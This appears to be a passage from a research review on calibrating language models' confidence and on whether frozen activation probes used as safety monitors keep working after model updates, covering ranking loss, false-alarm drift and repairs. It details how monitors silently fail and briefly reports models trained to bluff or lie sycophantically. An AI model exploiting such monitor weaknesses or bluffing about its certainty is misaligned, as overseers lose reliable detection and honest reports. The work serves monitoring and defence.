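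The RLCR model's stated confidence appears to have varied too little between easy and hard question sets. The model answered 12% of questions correctly on SimpleQA and 91% on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.34 on the first and 0.30 on the second. If it was consistently overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61%, a difference of only 15 points compared with 79 points for accuracy.

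A low ECE on one dataset can also be a coincidence. Plain RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because the model was always certain and was right 91% of the time. A second classifier, trained with a squared-error loss, had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on the school mathematics set GSM8K. It seems to have given low scores on both sets, which was accurate only for SimpleQA, where nearly every answer was wrong.

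The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Adding the instruction lowered the RLVR model's ECE on the six sets only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without the instruction, using about 40% fewer tokens. Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that gives half a point for abstaining, so "I don't know" is the better choice when the chance of being right is below 50%. The model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.35, probably because it learned only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. During the test, the model was also told never to abstain, so the test measured a skill that the training had not targeted.

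RLCR also lowered ECE on the other sets for two more models, from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.29 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on these sets than on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.23, so calibration isn't always best on the training subject, though it was for the first model.

### Accuracy on hard problems

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The drop can be larger on harder mathematics. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, it solved 32.8% of the AIME24 problems, compared with 40.0% for a GRPO model that also stated its confidence. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Over five benchmarks, the RLCR model averaged 56.5% and the GRPO model 57.4%. The same GRPO model reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so much of the apparent drop may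 come from the prompt.

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model, because training for accuracy raises confidence while training for calibration lowers it. Their proof leaves out that accuracy rises at least as fast as average confidence when right answers become more likely. This reduces overconfidence when it is measured by squared error.

A more likely cause is that RLCR applies one reward to the whole response. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, plain GRPO gives no training signal, but RLCR reinforces the attempt with the lowest stated confidence, including its reasoning. A right answer stated with 10% confidence also gets only 0.2 more reward than a wrong answer at the same confidence, so the incentive to solve hard problems is weak.

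The paper's own method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately. The reasoning receives the standard correctness reward. The stated confidence receives a penalty equal to its absolute distance from a target halfway between the answer's own result and the accuracy of its group. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.13 over the five benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR.

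Unlike squared error, a penalty based on absolute distance can be lowest when a model misstates its chance of being right. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and the model can't tell which. The target confidence is 0.625 for the right attempts and 0.125 for the wrong ones. Stating the true chance, 0.25, gives an average penalty of 0.19, but stating 0.125 lowers the penalty to 0.125. If six of the eight are right, the model gets the lowest penalty by stating 0.875 instead of 0.75. DCPO may therefore teach a model to understate its confidence when it is usually wrong and overstate it when it is usually right.

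### Newer methods on new subjects

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or code and tested it on both. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Maths, trained on maths | Maths, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
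| RLCR | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| DCPO | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

On mathematics, the RLCR and DCPO models trained on code were about as well calibrated as those trained on mathematics. On code, the models trained on mathematics had roughly two to three times the ECE of those trained on code, and the DCPO model was no better calibrated than the GRPO one. RLCR was again somewhat less accurate, solving 52% of the mathematics problems after training on code, compared with 55% for DCPO and 56% for GRPO.

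Fan and colleagues blame part of the problem on having the model write its confidence as a number. The models that did this used only a few different numbers, which gave an operator between 10 and 22 thresholds to choose from. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses the probability of one relative to the other as the confidence. This value varies continuously, so training can adjust it directly instead of through a reward. CREDO gave 372 thresholds in mathematics and 932 in code. After training on code, its ECE on mathematics was 0.12, the lowest in the comparison, with accuracy similar to that of the other methods.

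Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, kept the written confidence numbers but asked for two, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. They added a penalty to RLCR's reward for any gap between the two numbers when the answer is right, and for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of other questions. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE, on those six sets.

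| Model | Plain RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% / 0.50 | 46.0% / 0.20 | 47.3% / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 0.48 | 51.0% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% / 0.53 | 42.1% / 0.28 | 43.3% / 0.19 |

RL-ARC had a lower ECE than RLCR on all three models and was slightly more accurate. It improved ranking less, with AUROC unchanged at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for the Llama model, and up from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B. For the first two models, the lower ECE may mean only that stated confidence had moved closer to average accuracy. On mathematics itself, the Llama model solved 56.7% of problems with RL-ARC, more than the 52.1% with RLCR but fewer than the 59.5% with plain RLVR.

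In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) did not use stated confidence. Their method, CSR, samples eight answers to each training question and adds a second reward to the one for correctness. A right answer earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. If three samples correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and five name Sydney, each "Sydney" earns 3/7, or 0.43. If the five wrong samples named five different cities, each would earn 1. This discourages mistakes that the model repeats in every sample, which agreement among samples can't otherwise detect.

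The researchers trained the models on HotpotQA, then computed confidence from semantic entropy on three other sets of factual questions. For the Qwen model, average ECE on those sets was 0.11 with CSR and 0.24 with plain RLVR, and AUROC was 0.85 compared with 0.76. The Llama and Mistral models improved less. Accuracy with CSR stayed within about one percentage point of plain RLVR on the three sets, but the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 31% to 27%.

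The same experiment suggests that plain RLVR does less harm to agreement among samples than to stated confidence. The average AUROC of semantic entropy on the three new sets differed by less than 0.01 between the base and RLVR models in each family. ECE hardly changed for Qwen and Mistral and rose from 0.13 to 0.16 for Llama. The training was fairly light, with 10,000 questions and a gain of only two percentage points on HotpotQA for Qwen, so a longer run could still make the samples agree on wrong answers.

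## Probes kept in use while the model is updated

Training a probe takes labelled examples, so an operator may prefer to keep the old probe when a developer updates the model. A frozen probe keeps the same weights and threshold when the model changes. Most of the experiments described so far, including the comparison of sycophantic lying in base and chat models, fitted a new probe to each model, so they don't show whether a frozen probe would still work. An update could change the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, which would make the probe worse at ranking answers. It could also move all the scores up or down, which would leave the ranking intact but make the threshold wrong.

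### From base models to tuned versions

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on base models and applied them unchanged to tuned versions. They used mass-mean probes, a simple kind based on average activations, and read the activations at the end of a prompt containing two true and two false examples followed by the statement to classify. They tested on each of six sets of statements in turn, using a probe trained on the other five.

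The table shows the percentage of statements classified correctly in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with full post-training (Instruct).

| Statements about | SFT, own probe | SFT, base model's probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
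| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Element symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe was at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the tuned model's own probe, and it was better in eight of the twelve comparisons. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. But the probes were tested on simple statements supplied by researchers, not on the models' own mistakes. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a threshold meant to flag only 1% of true statements would work, because that threshold lies at the edge of the range of scores for true statements.

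The base model's refusal direction carried over less well after post-training. Removing it from the Instruct model's activations cut refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut them to 1%.

Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons cause the change in confidence after post-training. These neurons sit in the last layer and scale the model's output scores much as a temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the change. A truth probe may therefore keep working through an update that makes token probabilities overconfident.

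Newer experiments confirm that information about truth survives post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that truth probes for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models made fewer errors on the tuned versions than on the base versions, regardless of the number of training labels. Laubrock found that probes could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, both in six base models and in their tuned versions. Several of the base models still answered questions about those statements poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

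These results show that the information stays available, but a frozen probe also needs the model to keep representing it in the same way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that arithmetic errors were about equally easy to decode throughout RLVR, and infers that a base model's error probe should transfer to later checkpoints. Equal decodability makes transfer possible, but confirming it requires testing the original probe on those checkpoints with its weights and threshold unchanged.

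### Large drops after fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. The models were Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already tuned for chat. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. None was designed to predict errors, so the results apply to uncertainty probes only by analogy.

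Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA adjustments, which Duan either kept separate or merged into the weights. QLoRA trains these adjustments on a quantized model.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by type | 1.9% | 0% |
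| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 tests amount to far fewer independent ones, because each combination appears five times, with probes trained on different subsets of the same data, and the merged and separate adjustments caused almost exactly the same failures. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is still too large to be explained by this repetition, and it appeared in both models. Quantization is designed to preserve the model's outputs, which may also keep its activations nearly the same, whereas fine-tuning is not designed to do this.

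The type of probe mattered nearly as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the combinations for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that narrow features, such as the presence of a phone number, are easier to displace than broad ones. Nobody has made the same comparison for uncertainty probes, although Du and colleagues' results suggest that probes for simple factual truth are fairly stable.

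Probes that read the model's response may be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a small test with 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. Many error probes read the answer, so this difference could matter for them.

### Realigning the activations

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the combinations, and these typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the activations, but the old probe was reading the wrong direction. This suggests that mapping the new activations back into the old model's coordinates could restore the old probe's performance without labels or changes to the probe.

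The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model. If prompt $i$ has activation $\mathbf h_i$ in the old model and $\mathbf h'_i$ in the new one, a matrix $A$ can be fitted by least squares:

$$\min_A\sum_i\lVert A\mathbf h'_i-\mathbf h_i\rVert^2$$

The frozen probe then scores $A\mathbf h'$ instead of $\mathbf h'$. If fine-tuning had only rotated all the activations, $A$ would rotate them back. The method requires the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

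Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations, and it succeeded in all 111 that needed repair. Success meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. This standard is lenient, but typical results were much better. The personal information probe, which was the most fragile, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs so that each new activation was matched with the wrong old one.

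### How 1% becomes 15%

A probe can fail in use even if its AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold at which a probe for harmful prompts flagged 1% of benign ones, then replaced the model. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test, and all 18 would have met Duan's criteria.

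A shift in normally distributed scores can produce a change of this size. Suppose the scores of benign prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update adds 1.3 to every score, the flagged share becomes

$$1-\Phi(2.33-1.3)=1-\Phi(1.03)=0.15$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If the harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 1.96, the AUROC is 0.917 both before and after the shift, because both groups have moved together. The hit rate rises from 36% to 82%. In the actual worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, AUROC went from 0.917 to 0.911 and the hit rate from 40% to 79%.

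A change in the spread of the scores also affects the false-alarm rate, which would rise from 1% to 2.6% if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew by a fifth. Shire and Kim tested how much of the real change in the rate the mean and spread explain, using 63 combinations of update and layer. Changes in both together reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the combinations, compared with 73% for the shift in the mean alone. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, these figures were 77% for both together and 41% for the mean alone.

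A higher target false-alarm rate reduces the relative change but doesn't remove the problem. With a 5% target, the Mistral update multiplied the actual rate by about five, so the probe flagged roughly a quarter of benign prompts.

### Which updates move the threshold

The next table shows seven of the updates and the one that increased false alarms the most. RLVR is the last training stage of both OLMo-2 and Tülu 3.

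| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Hit rate before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% / 79% | 0.917 / 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% / 37% | 0.978 / 0.973 |
| Llama 8B chat, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% / 84% | 0.981 / 0.981 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% / 90% | 0.973 / 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% / 84% | 0.986 / 0.986 |
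| OLMo-2 7B, DPO to RLVR | 1.06 | 83% / 84% | 0.986 / 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 83% / 78% | 0.987 / 0.986 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO to RLVR | 0.91 | 83% / 81% | 0.987 / 0.987 |

The first factor is larger than 15.12 divided by 1.01 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

The second Mistral update caused the more dangerous kind of failure, because the probe missed far more harmful prompts than before while its lower false-alarm rate might look like an improvement. It was the only one of the 16 updates to cut that rate by half or more, and it also changed some of the model's attention settings, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

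Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the OLMo-2 threshold far more than DPO or RLVR did. But the researchers gave the base model plain text and the SFT model a chat format, which may account for part of the change. Other work also found the largest change at this stage. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the directions of probes that detect whether an OLMo model is being tested had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 across the SFT, DPO and final versions. The base model's direction had a similarity of only 0.72 with the others at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a probe for information given in the prompt rose from 0.79 to 0.95 during OLMo-2's SFT, then levelled off.

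Two anonymous studies from October 2026, which Shire and Kim summarise, followed frozen probes through the training stages of OLMo-3. *Fighting the drift* compares the frozen probes with probes refitted at each stage and finds that most of the gap between them appears after SFT. *The base case* uses a threshold set for 5% false alarms. It reports that the probes' rankings held up but the threshold drifted, and that updates to a tuned model shifted the threshold less than updates to the base model did.

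Probes trained on a chat model do not have to transfer across SFT, but they still have to transfer to new releases. Shire and Kim's study included four updates from one released chat model to the next, and two of them changed the false-alarm rate by at least a factor of two.

It is unclear whether training a model on the subject a probe detects damages the probe more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and on two safety datasets. The safety data moved the harmfulness probe's false-alarm rate much further from its target than the general instructions did, and the effect was largest after only 25 training steps. In Duan's tests, training on personal information did the most harm to probes for personal information, but safety training left the refusal probe fairly stable. It is therefore also unclear whether training a model to state calibrated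 confidence would disturb its uncertainty probe more than other training would.

The two studies' ranking results also differ. Shire and Kim found a median change in AUROC of about −0.009 in their own LoRA experiments, compared with Duan's −0.037, and could not identify the reason for the difference. Their smaller drop may be partly due to their method. They chose the best layer, averaged the activations over the prompt and trained on 3,200 prompts, whereas Duan tested six fixed layers at a single token with fewer than 700 training examples. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helped error probes transfer between datasets.

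### Rescoring stored prompts

Operators can detect threshold drift without new labels if they keep the benign prompts used to set the threshold. After an update, they run these prompts through the new model and count how many the frozen probe flags. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the count should be about 10, so a count of 150 means the threshold has drifted.

Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the stored prompts' scores. For a threshold $T$, it compares

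$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

before and after the update, and raises an alarm if the value has at least doubled or halved. They tried it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It caught 92% of the cases in which the real false-alarm rate had changed that much, and raised an alarm in 10% of the others. Simple counting caught 94%, with alarms in 11% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 2%.

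The operator can use the same prompts to set a new threshold, placing it so that 1% of their new scores lie at or above it. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02% in the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the hit rate. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble those the detector receives in use. *The base case* found that resetting the threshold on benign inputs from another source left the false-alarm rate off target.

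Realignment does not replace this check. Shire and Kim fitted the matrix $A$ in two ways and kept the original threshold. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 18 tests with a regularised least-squares fit, and in 10 of the 18 with a matrix that could only rotate or reflect the activations. Realignment may also fail to repair the ranking. *Fighting the drift* found that realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe but sometimes did worse than leaving the frozen probe unchanged.

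### Why error probes need fresh grades

Updating a model can change which questions it answers correctly, whereas benign prompts stay benign and true statements stay true. A detector of wrong answers uses correctly answered questions in place of benign prompts. The operator therefore has to store questions with known answers, have the updated model answer them, grade the results and reset the threshold using the answers that are now right. An automatic grader can grade answers to mathematics or trivia questions with little effort, but not most long texts.

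The share of flagged answers can't replace those grades, because an update can change the probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as the model's error rate.

*Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), another anonymous study that Shire and Kim describe, examines probes that predict errors in models that read images and text. It finds that post-training mostly shifts the scores up or down, so their ranking is preserved but the probabilities are no longer calibrated. The study re-centres the scores using unlabelled inputs, which works if the shift is the same for right and wrong answers. It also proves that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can give calibrated probabilities after every possible update.

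For example, if right answers score −1 on average, wrong ones score +1, and half the answers are wrong, the mean score is 0. If the mean is 0.4 after an update, the update could have added 0.4 to every score, and re-centring would be correct. But the error rate could instead have risen to 70% with no drift in the scores, and re-centring would then hide the extra errors.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when RLVR teaches a model to bluff, gives a clear case of threshold drift in a probe close to an uncertainty signal. The probe predicts, before the model answers, whether the answer can be derived, and a score above zero means that it can. On the base model used for one set of runs, the probe was 99% accurate. In the ten runs from that model that ended in collapse, the frozen probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but problems with no derivable answer had average scores between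 +2 and +13. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27. A higher threshold would still have separated the two groups fairly well, but the original threshold classified the typical unanswerable problem as answerable.

A misplaced threshold can sharply reduce a probe's accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% at the old threshold and 87% at one chosen with labels from that benchmark. Only the data changed in this test, not the model.

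### Carrying a probe to a different model

A new model may have a different number of layers or dimensions, so the old probe's weights no longer fit. Even when the dimensions match, the probe doesn't transfer if the models were trained independently. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same dimensions, and the probes performed at chance.

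Their alternative describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector $\mathbf g$, do the same for each anchor $j$ to get $\mathbf g_j$, and compute

$$r_j=\arccos\frac{\mathbf g^{\top}\mathbf g_j}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf g_j\rVert}$$

With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles regardless of the model's size. Rotating all the activations together leaves every angle unchanged, so an update that only did this would not harm the probe. The new model only has to process the anchors once, and the anchors don't need labels.

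In one test close to uncertainty detection, the probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem and predicts whether the final answer will be right. For the four models in the main comparison, an anchored probe trained on the model itself had an average AUROC of 0.82, and one transferred from another model reached 0.78. Ordinary probes trained on each model's own labelled solutions also reached 0.78. But when Bakker and Louizos moved the probe to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell to 0.52, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The probe's scores may not reveal such a failure, so the operator still needs some graded answers from the new model.

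Anchored probes also kept more of their AUROC than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and QLoRA. Those probes detected unsafe requests, and the AUROC results don't show whether a threshold set before fine-tuning would still work afterward.

*Pinocchio* (2026) estimates uncertainty for models whose internals the operator can't access. Its ability to rank answers from unseen models depended on the models used in training. Training on four highly capable models gave an average AUROC of 0.65, and adding three more, including less capable ones, raised it to 0.81. Calibration transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.26 on four unseen models despite an AUROC of 0.81. Fitting a correction to 100 labelled answers lowered the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08.
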